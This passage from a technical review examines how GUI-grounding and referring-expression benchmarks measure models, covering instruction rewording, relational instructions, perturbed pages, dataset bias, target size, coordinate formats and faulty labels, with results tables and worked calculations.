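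p = (65.8 − 54.3) ÷ (18.7 − 1.9) = 11.5 ÷ 16.8 ≈ 0.68

When 63% of the instructions are implicit, UGround is slightly ahead. If 75% were implicit, OmniParser would be ahead by about a point, although neither system would have changed. Benchmark designers choose the share of implicit instructions, often without saying so, and it may have little to do with how often real users name the button they want.

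The difference between the explicit and implicit columns may partly reflect which elements the instructions refer to, as well as how they are worded. A checkbox usually has no text of its own, so people tend to identify it by its surroundings. Checkboxes and switches are also hard to click accurately, and UGround scored 37.0% on them compared with 57.3% on text buttons. If implicit instructions refer to checkboxes and switches more often, some of UGround's 18.7-point loss comes from those elements being harder to click.

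UI-Vision's results also suggest that "implicit" covers two kinds of instruction that affect models differently. In Zhang and colleagues' tests with the benchmark's own instructions, UI-TARS-7B scored 20.1% on items that name the element, 24.3% on items that describe its function, and 8.4% on items that place it relative to a neighbour. UGround-7B and Phi-Ground-7B show the same pattern. Describing an element's function apparently didn't reduce these models' accuracy, whereas referring to its position removed most of it. Developers can't tell from a single score for implicit instructions which of these problems to work on.

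### When rewriting the instruction helps

If vague instructions cause errors, a system can rewrite them before it looks for the target. *MEGA-GUI* (Kwak, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) does this in the last of three additions to an existing model, UI-TARS-72B. The first zooms in on the likely part of the screen, and the second enlarges that crop. In the third, GPT-4o examines the crop, works out which program is open, and writes a more specific instruction. In the paper's example, "Share this" becomes an instruction to click the main "Share" button, the blue one in Figma's top-right toolbar.

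| Step added | ScreenSpot-Pro | OSWorld-G | ScreenSpot-v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zooming in | +28.5 | +2.2 | −0.9 |
| Enlarging the crop | +2.4 | +1.2 | +0.6 |
| Rewriting the instruction | +5.2 | +9.6 | +3.4 |

Zooming helped by far the most on ScreenSpot-Pro, where targets are tiny, and slightly lowered the score on ScreenSpot-v2, where they are large. Rewriting helped most on OSWorld-G. This suggests that many of UI-TARS-72B's remaining errors on OSWorld-G came from misunderstanding the instruction, while most on ScreenSpot-Pro came from failing to see the target. As with Phi-Ground, the rewriter could see the screen, so its gains reflect both clearer wording and help in solving the task. The gains also depend on the order of the steps, because Kwak and colleagues measured rewriting only after zooming and enlarging.

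An average gain can hide harm to individual items. On OSWorld-G's 564 items, a gain of 9.6 points is about 54 more correct answers, but the rewriter could have fixed 54 items and broken none, or fixed 84 and broken 30. Breakages are likely because a rewriter that misunderstands "Share this" will describe the wrong button in convincing detail, and the clicking model will find it. Zhang and colleagues saw this happen with o4-mini, which placed a button in its usual corner when it was in the middle of the screen. With the original instruction, a model that knew the program might still have clicked correctly. If the rewriter broke nothing, a developer should rewrite every instruction, but if it broke 30 items, it would be better to rewrite only the ambiguous ones. To identify those, the developer needs the result for each item under both wordings.

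## Testing wording by rewriting the same items

The cleanest way to measure the effect of wording is to keep each picture and its target, change only the expression, and compare the results item by item.

The tester samples benchmark items and writes several expressions for each. People then check that every expression still refers only to the target. The tester runs the system on all the expressions with the same settings and scoring rule, and records each hit or miss, because two wordings with the same average score can succeed on different items.

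The meaning of a difference in score depends on what the rewrite changed. Suppose the target is a save button that shows a floppy disk and no text, and the original instruction is "Save the file".

| Type of rewrite | Example | What a change in score indicates |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase, which keeps the information | "Store this document" | Sensitivity to phrasing |
| Change of skill | "Click the icon to the right of 'Open'" | A difference between recognising things by function and finding them by position |
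| Added information | "Click the floppy-disk icon at the top left" | How many errors came from not knowing what to look for |

Only the paraphrase tests robustness to wording in the strict sense. The other rewrites help explain why a system fails, but a lower score on a rewrite that tests a different skill doesn't show that the system is sensitive to phrasing.

### Checking the rewrites

Language models can easily produce rewrites, but they sometimes write a fluent description of the wrong element. Shi and colleagues measured how well automatic checks catch this error. They trained BiGrounder partly by having it write instructions for known targets. People labelled 300 of these instructions and found 27 wrong. A filter that compared each instruction's meaning with the original's caught only 5 of the 27, while a language model acting as judge caught 20. The filter accepted "Click the star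 to follow the repository" as a match for "Click star to save this page", although the two refer to different buttons.

The best filter had the model follow each instruction and kept those for which at least one attempt landed on the target. It caught 25 of the 27 wrong instructions and discarded 13 of the 273 correct ones. This filter works well for choosing training data, but testers can't run it with the system they are testing, because it would remove the wordings on which that system fails.

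People therefore need to do the final check. One strict method is to show them the screenshot and the instruction without the answer and ask them to click. "Check shopping cart" would fail because some people would click the icon and others the words. The tester could then make the instruction more specific or accept either box.

Some bad items are likely to survive automatic checks. In *GUI-PRIMITIVES* (Jahin and Parvez, 2026), five people judged 196 items that had passed such checks, and the majority rejected 11 (5.6%). If a rewrite lowers a score by 3 points, errors at that rate could explain the whole drop.

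### Four wordings for each target

Shi and colleagues built a paraphrase test from OSWorld-G, using the version of its instructions that requires no knowledge of the software. GPT-4o wrote three new versions of each of the 564 instructions, making 2,256 including the originals. It had to keep the same target and level of detail while varying the verb, the order of clauses, the spatial terms or the visual features it emphasised. People then checked the new versions and corrected any that were ambiguous or had drifted from the original meaning.

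The any-correct rate is the share of targets that a model finds with at least one of the four wordings, and the all-correct rate is the share it finds with all four.

| Model | Original wording | Any-correct | All-correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 65.3% | 73.4% | 56.0% |
| BiGrounder-4B, trained from it | 69.5% | 75.3% | 60.5% |

For Qwen3-VL-4B, the gap between the two rates is 17.4 points. As a share of the targets that the model found at least once, this is

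(73.4 − 56.0) ÷ 73.4 ≈ 0.24

So the model missed about 24% of the targets that it found when the instruction was worded differently. An ordinary benchmark can't measure this because it has only one instruction per item.

BiGrounder's share was about 20%. Its training raised the all-correct rate by 4.5 points and the any-correct rate by only 1.9, so it mostly made the model more reliable on targets that Qwen3-VL-4B could already find with some wording. A version trained with reinforcement learning on fixed instructions still had a gap of 16.3 points. Training on its own reworded instructions reduced BiGrounder's gap to 14.8.

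The 24% may overstate sensitivity to phrasing alone. GPT-4o could emphasise different visual features, so one version might mention a button's colour and another its position. If a model finds the button only when given its position, the reason may be that position is a more useful clue, rather than the choice of words. The test also includes OSWorld-G's 54 impossible instructions, of which Qwen3-VL-4B refused only one in the original wording. These instructions lower both rates but probably have little effect on the 24%.

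### Repeated runs as a control

A gap between the any-correct and all-correct rates doesn't prove that wording caused it. Suppose a model samples its answers and has an 80% chance of hitting every target, whatever the wording. With four attempts at each target, the expected rates are

any-correct = 1 − 0.2⁴ ≈ 99.8%

all-correct = 0.8⁴ ≈ 41%

The gap is 59 points even though the wording has no effect. With eight attempts, the all-correct rate would fall to 17%, so these rates can be compared only between tests with the same number of wordings.

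The control is to run one wording four times with the same settings and calculate the same two rates. If four runs of the original wording give 70% and 60%, while four different wordings give 73% and 56%, about 10 points of the 17-point gap would have appeared without any change in wording. The other 7 points are the estimated effect of wording.

This much variation is realistic. When Zhang and colleagues trained their Phi-Ground models, repeated attempts at the same example with the same instruction gave a mix of right and wrong answers about 30% of the time.

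Shi and colleagues used greedy decoding, so repeating an instruction should give the same click, and random sampling doesn't explain their gap. But some clicks fall so close to the edge of a button that almost any change to the input could move them outside it. With greedy decoding, a better control than a second run is a trivial edit, such as adding a full stop to the instruction or shifting the screenshot by one pixel. If such edits change the result on 5% of items and a paraphrase changes it on 12%, the choice of words probably accounts for about 7 points.

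### Naming the target or placing it

A rewrite that requires a different skill can have a much larger effect. In *GUI-Perturbed*, Wang, Sikka and colleagues (2026) generated two instructions for each of 390 steps from archived web pages. The direct instruction names the target, as in "Click on 'Submit' button". The relational instruction identifies the target by its position relative to the nearest interactive element, as in "Click on the button above 'Email'".

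They tested three related models. Qwen2.5-VL-7B is a general model that reads text and images. UI-TARS-1.5-7B is that model after extensive further training on screens. GTA1-7B is UI-TARS-1.5 after reinforcement learning that rewarded accurate clicks. The scores below are averages of runs with and without written reasoning, except for the published ScreenSpot-v2 scores.

| Model | ScreenSpot-v2 | Direct | Relational |
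|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 88.8% | 86.9% | 45.0% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 89.7% | 91.0% | 35.0% |
| GTA1-7B | 92.4% | 92.8% | 65.8% |

The relational wording reversed the order of Qwen2.5-VL and UI-TARS-1.5. UI-TARS-1.5 was 4.1 points ahead when the instruction named the target and 10 points behind when it didn't. Their ScreenSpot-v2 scores differ by less than a point, so one could not have predicted the reversal from that benchmark.

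Wang and colleagues suggest that supervised training on screens made UI-TARS-1.5 better at matching names to elements but worse at spatial reasoning, and that GTA1's reinforcement learning then helped. The scores fit this explanation, but exposure to similar instructions may also have contributed. GTA1's training data include UI-Vision, so the model may have been trained on that benchmark's spatial instructions, which are much like the relational ones.

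Writing out its reasoning before answering helped UI-TARS-1.5. Its drop from direct to relational instructions was 63.3 points without reasoning and 48.7 with it, so failure to see the elements doesn't explain all of its errors. GTA1 did worse with reasoning on both types of instruction, but the unfamiliar prompt could be responsible. GTA1 had no reasoning format of its own, so the testers gave it one adapted from UI-TARS-1.5.

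The relational instructions also have limits because a program wrote them by filling in templates. It took element types from the web pages' code, which produced instructions such as "Click on 'Notifications' div" that ordinary users wouldn't write. The relational template also omits the word "nearest". If three buttons are above "Email", most people would probably choose the closest, but clicking either of the others would also satisfy the instruction. Reviewers were supposed to reject ambiguous instructions. Asking people to follow the relational instructions without seeing the answers would show how many ambiguous ones the reviewers missed.

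Within those limits, the results support a claim about four simple relations (above, below, left and right) on web pages. They don't show how the models would handle looser descriptions, such as "the box under where you put your name".

### Counting changes in both directions

Wang and colleagues also altered the pages. They displayed each one at 70% browser zoom, with new styles and a different order of buttons, or with smaller text. They paired each altered page with both types of instruction, so they could compare every result with the one for the same instruction on the original page.

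The table combines all three models, both types of instruction, and runs with and without reasoning, for a total of 4,680 comparisons per alteration.

| Alteration | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Share of results changed | Net loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% zoom | 485 | 241 | 15.5% | 5.2 points |
| New styles and button order | 378 | 320 | 14.9% | 1.2 points |
| Smaller text | 267 | 233 | 10.7% | 0.7 points |

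Restyling the page changed almost as many individual results as zooming did, though it caused little net loss. Someone who relies on an agent to click a particular button every day will notice if the agent starts missing that button after a redesign, even if it now finds another one it used to miss.

They used McNemar's test to check whether a net loss was larger than chance would explain. The test suits any comparison of two conditions on the same items, including two wordings. It leaves out items whose result stayed the same and checks whether the remaining changes split more unevenly between losses and gains than fair coin tosses would. They ran it separately for 12 combinations of model, instruction type and reasoning. The loss was statistically significant in 9 of the 12 for zoom, in 1 for restyling and in none for smaller text. Smaller text had no detectable average effect but still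 changed 10.7% of results, which suggests that many of these models' answers are unstable.

Wang and colleagues interpret the zoom result as evidence that models memorise where elements appear at a fixed scale, but target size is a simpler explanation. At 70% zoom, a button has 49% of its original area, so an error of a few pixels is more likely to miss it. Testing at 130% zoom would help to separate the two explanations, because accuracy should fall again if models have memorised positions but rise if target size is the cause.

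Zooming out also hurt accuracy more when the instructions were relational. The models lost between 11% and 15% of their correct answers with relational instructions, compared with between 4% and 7% with direct ones. A relational instruction requires the model to locate two elements, and zooming out shrinks both.

### Changing the relation so that the target moves

Jahin and Parvez reversed the usual design by keeping the screenshot and the reference element but changing the relation, so that the correct answer moved from one candidate to another. For example, "the button to the left of Save" might become "the button to the right of Save". A model that ignores the relation and always chooses the more prominent button gets exactly one of the two right. The benchmark has 497 such pairs, or 994 items, covering seven types of relation, such as above or below, nearest or farthest, and inside or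 outside a panel.

The best of the 19 models, Claude Opus 4.7, scored only 31.3%, though stronger models have appeared since. Between 60% and 92% of clicks landed on neither candidate. When a click did land on a candidate, it was the correct one about 90% of the time for left and right, above and below, and nearest and farthest. For containment and for elements partly covered by a pop-up, it was correct about 55% of the time, which was statistically indistinguishable from chance.

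Jahin and Parvez conclude that most failures came from locating the candidates rather than from misunderstanding the relation. That may be right, but a click on neither candidate doesn't always mean the model failed to locate them. If the instruction is "the button to the left of Save" and the model clicks Save, it has found the reference element but failed to apply the relation. Counting clicks on the reference element separately would show how often this happens.

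The 90% figure also hides a preference for the left. Among clicks that landed on a candidate, 97% were correct for "left of" but only 72% for "right of". Testers should therefore report each relation separately, not only the average over both halves of a pair.

In another experiment, Jahin and Parvez put numbered marks on the two candidates and asked the models to choose between them. Accuracy rose from 30% to 87% for GPT-5, from 22% to 57% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, from 10% to 52% for OS-Atlas-7B and from 31% to 40% for Claude Opus 4.7. Guessing between two marks gives 50%, so only GPT-5 showed that it could usually apply the relation once it knew the candidates. Claude Opus 4.7 scored below the level of guessing, which may indicate trouble with the marks or the answer format.

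In 253 of the 497 pairs, other words changed along with the relation, such as the verb or the noun for the target. Only the relation changed in the remaining 244. Most of the items use artificial screens. On the 290 items with real screenshots, about 96% of clicks missed both candidates, so there is little evidence about how models interpret relations on real software.

### Supplying what the instruction leaves out

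Xie and colleagues wrote OSWorld-G's second, "refined" set of instructions for a reader with very little experience of graphical interfaces. They changed "Open the filter function for search settings" to an instruction to click the button with a funnel icon, to the right of the "search settings" bar, so the task no longer required a model to link the funnel icon with filtering.

Xie and colleagues tested their own Jedi models on the original instructions, and Shi and colleagues list the same models' scores on the refined ones.

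| Model | Original instructions | Refined instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Jedi-3B | 50.9% | 61.0% |
| Jedi-7B | 54.1% | 63.8% |

The refined wording added about 10 points, or 55 to 57 items. Xie and colleagues also found that, with the refined wording, Jedi performed about as well as the much larger UI-TARS-72B. They conclude that small models can already locate elements well enough and mainly lack background knowledge.

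The funnel example, however, describes both what the button looks like, which replaces knowledge of the software, and where it is, which makes the search easier for any model. An intermediate version, such as "Open the filter function to the right of the 'search settings' bar", could separate these effects because it gives the position but still requires the model to recognise the icon. If this version recovered most of the 10 points, missing knowledge would be a less convincing explanation.

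Scores on the original and refined instructions are easy to confuse. Wang and colleagues report OSWorld-G scores of 64.2% for UI-TARS-1.5-7B and 67.7% for GTA1-7B. Shi and colleagues report the same figures for the refined version, so both scores probably come from the refined instructions. Jedi-7B scores 63.8% on those instructions, so the two models lead it by only 0.4 and 3.9 points. Comparing them with Jedi-7B's 54.1% on the original instructions would make the leads appear to be 10.1 and 13.6 points.

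### Following failures through better descriptions

Rewriting can also help sort a model's errors by cause. Zhang and colleagues did this with a 4-billion-parameter Phi-Ground model on 1,534 items from ScreenSpot-Pro. They began with the benchmark's instructions. At each later stage, they retested only the items the model had still failed, giving it a better description or more attempts.

| Stage | What the model received | Newly solved | Still failing |
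|---|---|---|---|
| A | The benchmark's instruction | 583 | 951 |
| B | A description by o4-mini, which saw the screenshot but not the answer | 292 | 659 |
| C | A description by o4-mini, which also saw the correct box, with corrections by people | 236 | 423 |
| D | Seven more rounds of writing a description as in stage C and clicking | 88 | 335 |

On this reading, about 31% of the original failures happened because the instruction needed interpretation that the small model couldn't provide but o4-mini could. In one example, the model clicked a label's text when the user needed the empty box beside it. Another 25% became solvable only when the writer of the description knew the answer, which suggests o4-mini had misunderstood the request or described the wrong place.

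Better descriptions did not help with the last 335 items. Of these, 117 had non-English text in or near the target, and most of Phi-Ground's training data came from English web pages. Other difficulties included extremely wide screens and regions that are hard to describe, such as one blank cell in a large table.

Only failed items move to the next stage, so this procedure counts the items that a rewrite fixes but not those it breaks. Other results from Zhang and colleagues allow a rough estimate of the second number. By the end of stage B, the model had solved 875 items (57.0%) with at least one of the two wordings. With only o4-mini's descriptions, it scored 51.5% on the whole benchmark. If the descriptions were similar in both tests, the difference of 5.5 points represents about 85 items that the model solved with the original instruction but not with the description, compared with 292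 that the rewriting fixed.

Stage D has a different problem, because seven more attempts allow lucky hits. Zhang and colleagues attribute the 88 newly solved items to the model's preference for certain styles of description, and they call the effect minor. But suppose the model had only a 3.3% chance of hitting each target on any attempt, whatever the style. The chance of at least one hit in seven attempts would be

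1 − 0.967⁷ ≈ 0.21

Applied to 423 items, this gives about 89 hits, almost exactly the observed number. Real items differ in difficulty, so the calculation doesn't prove that luck explains the result, but it shows that style isn't needed to explain it. Counting successes for each item would help, because a target that the model hit with six of the seven new descriptions probably wasn't luck, while one that it hit only once could easily have been. The model should also get seven more attempts with the benchmark's own instructions, since some of the 951 original failures might have disappeared without any rewriting.

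## Images, labels and scoring rules that differ between datasets

Two datasets whose items are worded the same way can still differ in their images, labels and scoring rules. Any of these differences can change a score, so a tester needs to know which one did before concluding that a system failed to generalise.

### Recognising a dataset from one picture

Torralba and Efros (2011), in *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias*, showed that image datasets have recognisable styles. They took 1,000 images from each of 12 object-recognition datasets and trained a simple classifier to name each image's dataset. It classified 39% of new images correctly, compared with 8% for guessing. Differences in subject could explain this, since some datasets covered street scenes and others single objects, so they repeated the test on cropped pictures of cars from five datasets. The classifier scored 61%, compared with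 20% for guessing. Caltech-101 had mostly side views, ImageNet had many racing cars, and small objects often hid part of the cars in LabelMe.

To see how much these styles hurt performance, they trained a classifier on each of six datasets to recognise images containing cars, then tested each classifier on all six. The table gives average precision for four of the datasets.

| Trained on | SUN09 | PASCAL | ImageNet | Caltech-101 |
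|---|---|---|---|---|
| SUN09 | 28.2 | 16.3 | 14.6 | 16.9 |
| PASCAL | 10.1 | 35.2 | 43.9 | 44.2 |
| ImageNet | 11.4 | 36.0 | 57.4 | 52.3 |
| Caltech-101 | 7.5 | 19.5 | 33.1 | 96.9 |

Across the six datasets, the classifiers averaged 53.4 on their own dataset and 27.5 on the others. The size of the drop depended on which two datasets were compared and which of them was used for training. The ImageNet classifier did as well on PASCAL as PASCAL's own classifier, while the PASCAL classifier fell 13.5 points short on ImageNet.

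Some of the drop in performance came from images without the object. For a related detection task, Torralba and Efros kept each dataset's test objects but drew the background images from all six datasets. Performance fell by about 20% on three popular datasets, which suggests that the detectors had partly learned to distinguish cars and people from one dataset's usual backgrounds.

Those datasets were small by current standards. Liu and He (2024), in *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, repeated the experiment with large web collections that developers use for pre-training. Their main test used YFCC (photographs from Flickr), CC (captioned web images) and DataComp (captioned images from the Common Crawl web archive). With a million training images from each, a modern network correctly identified the source of 84.7% of new images, compared with 33.3% for guessing. As a control, they drew three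 random samples from YFCC and treated them as separate datasets. Networks could memorise small samples, but on new images they did no better than guessing.

Twenty volunteers with a background in machine learning averaged 45.4% on the task, even though they could browse labelled examples for as long as they liked. A network with only 7,000 parameters scored 72.4%.

Liu and He also trained a network on each of six collections without labels and measured its loss on all six (lower is better). Each network did best on its own collection, but some margins were small. DataComp and LAION both come from Common Crawl, and the networks trained on them had losses of 1.772 and 1.787 on DataComp. The network trained on YFCC had a loss of 2.668 there.

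### What gives the source away

Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026), in *What Are We Really Measuring?*, argue that these classifiers rely heavily on image size. The collections contain images of different sizes, and resizing them to a standard size leaves faint traces. When Saleknia and Sabokrou gave three trained networks 1,000 meaningless textures of 100 by 100 pixels, a common size in DataComp, each network assigned between 746 and 831 of them to DataComp. Shrinking all the real images to 112 pixels and then enlarging them to 224 lowered accuracy from 84–87% to 68–72%, although this also removes detail from the images.

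They then grouped the images by features from DINOv2, a general image model, without using the dataset labels. The groups matched the datasets only 47.0% of the time, from which they conclude that the datasets hardly differ in content. That conclusion is too strong, because clustering finds the largest differences between pictures, such as animals versus buildings, and two datasets can contain both in different proportions. A simple classifier trained on the same features with dataset labels reached 66.9% accuracy.

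In *Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets*, Zeng, Yin and Liu (2024) give better evidence that the collections differ in content as well as in image processing. They had a model write a one-sentence caption for each image, then trained a text classifier to identify the source dataset from the caption alone. The classifier was right 63.8% of the time, and captions can't preserve traces of resizing. They also found that YFCC has more outdoor scenes with people and DataComp has more digital graphics.

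A tester can run the same experiment on screenshots from the source data and the target benchmark. High classifier accuracy would show that the two differ, but the difference might be harmless, such as a compression setting that doesn't affect clicks. Ben-David and colleagues' divergence estimate has the same weakness, because it also relies on a classifier that separates two sources. To find out whether a difference matters, the tester has to change it and measure the effect.

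### Target size and resolution

When Zhang and colleagues trained Phi-Ground, they varied the target size but kept the programs and instructions the same. They shrank each training screenshot by a random amount and pasted it at a random place on a white canvas, so the model trained on much smaller targets.

| Test set | Ordinary training | With random resizing |
|---|---|---|
| ScreenSpot-v2, desktop | 85.9% | 85.9% |
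| ScreenSpot-v2, web | 84.7% | 85.1% |
| ScreenSpot-v2, mobile | 88.1% | 88.3% |
| ScreenSpot-Pro | 24.8% | 32.8% |

The gain was 8.0 points on ScreenSpot-Pro, where the average target covers 0.07% of the screen, and at most 0.4 points on ScreenSpot-v2. At least 8 points of the model's original shortfall on ScreenSpot-Pro were therefore not caused by unfamiliar professional software. Pasting at random places also varied the targets' positions, so smaller targets may not explain the whole gain.

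Scores also depend on how many pixels reach the model. Phi-Ground resizes a screenshot to fit a grid of tiles, each 336 pixels square. Increasing the maximum number of tiles from 6 to 15 raised the score on ScreenSpot-Pro from 18.7% to 30.6%, while scores on the three parts of ScreenSpot-v2 changed by between −0.4 and +2.1 points. If the screenshot fills the grid, a square target covering 0.07% of it is about 22 pixels wide with 6 tiles and 34 with 15.

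Zooming in at test time, as MEGA-GUI does, has a similar effect. In *Zoom in, Click out*, Jiang, Xie and colleagues (2025) used zooming to raise the score of UI-Venus-72B, a model built for screens, from 61.9% to 73.1% on ScreenSpot-Pro without training. It also turned some correct answers into wrong ones, because the crop removed context that the model needed.

Photographs show the same effect. *Revisiting Referring Expression Comprehension Evaluation in the Era of Large Multimodal Models* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2024) introduces a benchmark called Ref-L4 and reports accuracy by object size. It defines an object as small if a square of the same area would be under 128 pixels wide, and large if it would be over 256.

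| Model | RefCOCO | Ref-L4, all | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ONE-PEACE | 92.2% | 70.8% | 22.2% | 83.3% | 83.8% |
| CogVLM-Grounding | 92.4% | 81.7% | 75.1% | 86.4% | 77.9% |

The models are almost equal on RefCOCO but 10.9 points apart on Ref-L4. Small objects make up 21% of Ref-L4's items, so they contribute

0.206 × (75.1 − 22.2) ≈ 10.9 points

Small objects account for the entire difference between the two models, which both score about 83.4% on medium and large objects combined. RefCOCO could hardly have revealed ONE-PEACE's weakness on small objects, because the smallest objects in RefCOCO are about 105 pixels wide. The smallest objects in Ref-L4 also come from another collection of photographs, so unfamiliar images may have lowered ONE-PEACE's score too.

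### Target position

Zhang and colleagues plotted the targets in several training datasets taken from web pages and found almost none on the right side of the screen. Web designers usually put sidebars on the left and leave the right for the scroll bar. A model trained mainly on such pages will have had little practice clicking near the right edge, where many desktop programs have tool panels.

To correct this, they divided the screen into a grid of 50 by 50 cells and sampled targets evenly across them. When web pages made up 30% of the training data, this raised the score on ScreenSpot-Pro from 31.5% to 33.1%, while the score on ScreenSpot-v2 fell from 85.8% to 85.5%. The gain amounts to only about 25 items, and their sampling also favoured icons, so this is weak evidence that position matters much.

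A tester can look for the problem by comparing a model's accuracy on targets of similar size on the left and right of the screen. Testing a second model with different training data helps, because if both models do worse on the right, the items there may be harder.

### Points, boxes and coordinate systems

The form of a model's answer can change its score even if the model has found the right element. Zhang and colleagues trained the same model to answer in four ways and scored each version on ScreenSpot-v2 by its clicks and by the share of boxes with an IoU of at least 0.5. The version that gave only a point took its box from OmniParser, a tool that lists the elements on a screen.

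| Answer | Click accuracy | IoU of at least 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Point, with a box from OmniParser | 85.5% | 39.3% |
| Two opposite corners | 84.7% | 59.6% |
| One corner, width and height | 84.2% | 58.9% |
| Centre, width and height | 85.0% | 57.1% |

The point version was best at clicking but by far the worst on boxes. The IoU threshold can also change which model scores higher. On Ref-L4, SPHINX scored higher than OFA-Large at a threshold of 0.5 (74.8% against 72.5%) but lower at 0.9 (21.2% against 45.0%), because its boxes were looser.

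Mismatched coordinates are worse, since they can turn nearly every correct answer into a miss. Phi-Ground gives positions in thousandths of the screen's width and height, so the correct answer for a shopping-cart icon at (1801, 47) on a 1920 by 1080 screen is (938, 44). A scoring program that reads this as pixels will place the click near the middle of the top edge and record a miss. Similarly, if a model gives the icon's box as corner, width and height (1780, 24, 40, 40), and the program reads the last two numbers as the opposite corner, it will place the click at (910, 32).

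A mismatch of this kind may explain why Qwen2.5-VL scored so low on UI-Vision. Shi and colleagues list the 7-billion-parameter version at 0.9% and the 3-billion-parameter version at 0.7%. UI-Vision screens have an average of 71 labelled elements, so picking one at random would score about 1.4%. The 7-billion-parameter version scored 86.5% on ScreenSpot-v2 and 27.6% on ScreenSpot-Pro, where the targets are tiny, so it should not do worse than random choice on other desktop programs.

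Feizi and colleagues raised an older Qwen model's score from 0.9% to 16.5% with a different prompt. This was probably the same model, since the lower scores match. If so, the 0.9% is a poor measure of the model's ability to locate things. The model could have used another coordinate scale, answered in a form that the scoring program couldn't read, or refused to answer, and only its raw answers would show which.

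The low score of 0.9% also makes later training look more effective. BiGrounder's version of this model scored 32.1%, which is 31.2 points higher than 0.9% but only 15.6 points higher than 16.5%.

### Three scores for one model

UI-TARS-1.5-7B has at least three published scores on ScreenSpot-Pro. The table also includes its scores on two other benchmarks, which help to narrow down why the ScreenSpot-Pro scores differ.

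| Reported by | Origin of the scores | ScreenSpot-v2 | ScreenSpot-Pro | UI-Vision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | The paper that introduced GTA1 | 89.7% | 42.0% | not given |
| Zhang and colleagues | Their own test | 89.0% | 42.6% | 22.3% |
| Shi and colleagues | Earlier reports | 90.3% | 49.6% | 20.8% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Their own test, with descriptions by o4-mini | 92.2% | 48.8% | 29.4% |

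The difference between 42.0% and 42.6% is about nine items, which a small change in the prompt or a different list of items could cause. Zhang and colleagues used 1,534 of the 1,581 items in their error analysis. If a model failed on all 47 of the others, leaving them out would raise its score from 42.0% to 43.3%.

The 49.6% is 7 points higher than Zhang and colleagues' result, or about 111 items, so something larger must have changed. Better instructions could explain this score, since o4-mini's descriptions raised the score to 48.8%, but those descriptions don't match the other two scores in the row, which they raised well above the ones that Shi and colleagues list.

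Different limits on image size would better explain the disagreement. The reports nearly agree on ScreenSpot-v2 and UI-Vision and differ mainly on ScreenSpot-Pro, which is known for its very high-resolution screenshots. If one group shrank the screenshots more than another before giving them to the model, the scores would differ most on ScreenSpot-Pro. This is an inference, and running the model at two image sizes would test it.

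The choice of score for UI-TARS-1.5-7B affects how much further training appears to help. GTA1-7B, a further-trained version of that model, scores 50.1% in both Wang and colleagues' table and Shi and colleagues'. Because the tables give UI-TARS-1.5-7B different scores, the extra training appears to have added 8.1 points in one and 0.5 in the other. A chart by Jiang and colleagues lists UI-TARS-1.5-7B at 61.6%, though that score may belong to a larger model in the same series. Anyone measuring an improvement should run both models with the same prompt, image size and items.

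### Faulty labels

Labels can be wrong as well as unconventional. Chen and colleagues checked the validation and test items of the three RefCOCO datasets by hand. They judged as faulty 3,054 of the 21,586 items in RefCOCO (14%), 5,201 of the 21,373 in RefCOCO+ (24%) and 675 of the 14,498 in RefCOCOg (5%). The faults included typing errors, phrases that didn't match the target and inaccurate boxes.

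They removed these items and scored several models again. Every score rose, by between 1.6 and 3.1 points. This is a small change for a dataset in which a quarter of the items are faulty, so the models must have agreed with most of the faulty labels. The rate of agreement follows from the published scores, because the score on all items is a weighted average:

score on all items = (1 − e) × score on sound items + e × score on faulty items

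Here e is the share of faulty items, which is 0.243 for RefCOCO+. For ONE-PEACE, the score on faulty items is

(88.14 − 0.757 × 90.79) ÷ 0.243 ≈ 80%

| Model on RefCOCO+ | All items | Sound items | Faulty items (derived) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ONE-PEACE, fine-tuned | 88.1% | 90.8% | 80% |
| CogVLM-Grounding | 88.6% | 91.4% | 80% |
| OFA-L, fine-tuned | 85.1% | 87.4% | 78% |
| Qwen-VL | 82.5% | 85.6% | 73% |
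| OFA-L, not fine-tuned | 77.6% | 80.5% | 68% |

Much of this agreement is probably harmless. "Whtie cup" contains an error but still identifies the cup, and a box that is slightly too wide can still overlap a good prediction enough for it to count as correct. If a phrase fits two cups equally well, a model will pick the annotator's cup about half the time by chance, and more often if it has learned the annotators' habits, such as describing the largest cup. Agreement is more worrying when the phrase clearly describes one object but the label marks another, because a model that returns the marked object may have memorised the label or learned the same mistake from similar training items.

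The scores for the two versions of OFA-L give no clear sign that the model learned the faults. Fine-tuning added 9.4 points on faulty items and 6.9 on sound ones, but the model had more errors to correct on the faulty items, and fine-tuning removed a smaller share of them (30%, compared with 35% on the sound items). Results for each type of fault would be more informative, because agreement despite a typing error means something different from agreement with a box around the wrong object.

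The same calculation for RefCOCOg gives ONE-PEACE only 57% on faulty items. Faults there are rarer but probably more serious.

Cleaning also slightly reduced the apparent benefit of fine-tuning. On RefCOCO+, the fine-tuned OFA-L scored 7.5 points higher than the version without fine-tuning across all items, and 6.9 points higher on the items kept after cleaning.

### Correcting a benchmark or building a new one

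Correcting a benchmark's faulty items avoids the change in difficulty that removing them can cause. Crowded photographs are harder to describe and probably have more faults, so removing faulty items may make the benchmark easier, even for a model that was never misled by a label.

Wu and colleagues made ScreenSpot-v2 by correcting wrong or ambiguous annotations in about 11% of ScreenSpot's items. The same clicks could therefore score up to about 11 points higher or lower on the new version, so comparing one model's ScreenSpot score with another's ScreenSpot-v2 score could easily rank the two models in the wrong order.

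Chen and colleagues built Ref-L4 starting from their cleaned items. It has 45,341 descriptions of 18,653 objects in 9,735 photographs, and no training split. About three-quarters of the objects come from the cleaned RefCOCO datasets and the rest from the test portion of Objects365, which widens the range from fewer than 80 classes to 365. They chose mostly large, crowded Objects365 photographs and took no more than 35 objects from each class.

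GPT-4V drafted Ref-L4's descriptions from images in which each object was circled in red. GPT-4 then produced rephrased versions, and people reviewed the results. The descriptions average 24.2 words, compared with 3.6 in RefCOCO, so Ref-L4 also changes the wording. When asked for bounding boxes, GPT-4V located only 9.9% of the objects, although it had drafted their descriptions.

Ref-L4 reduces label errors and covers more object sizes and classes, but it is not a clean test of transfer to new photographs. Most of its objects are in COCO images that many models trained on. The models that Chen and colleagues compared did better on those images and worst on Objects365 classes that COCO lacks.

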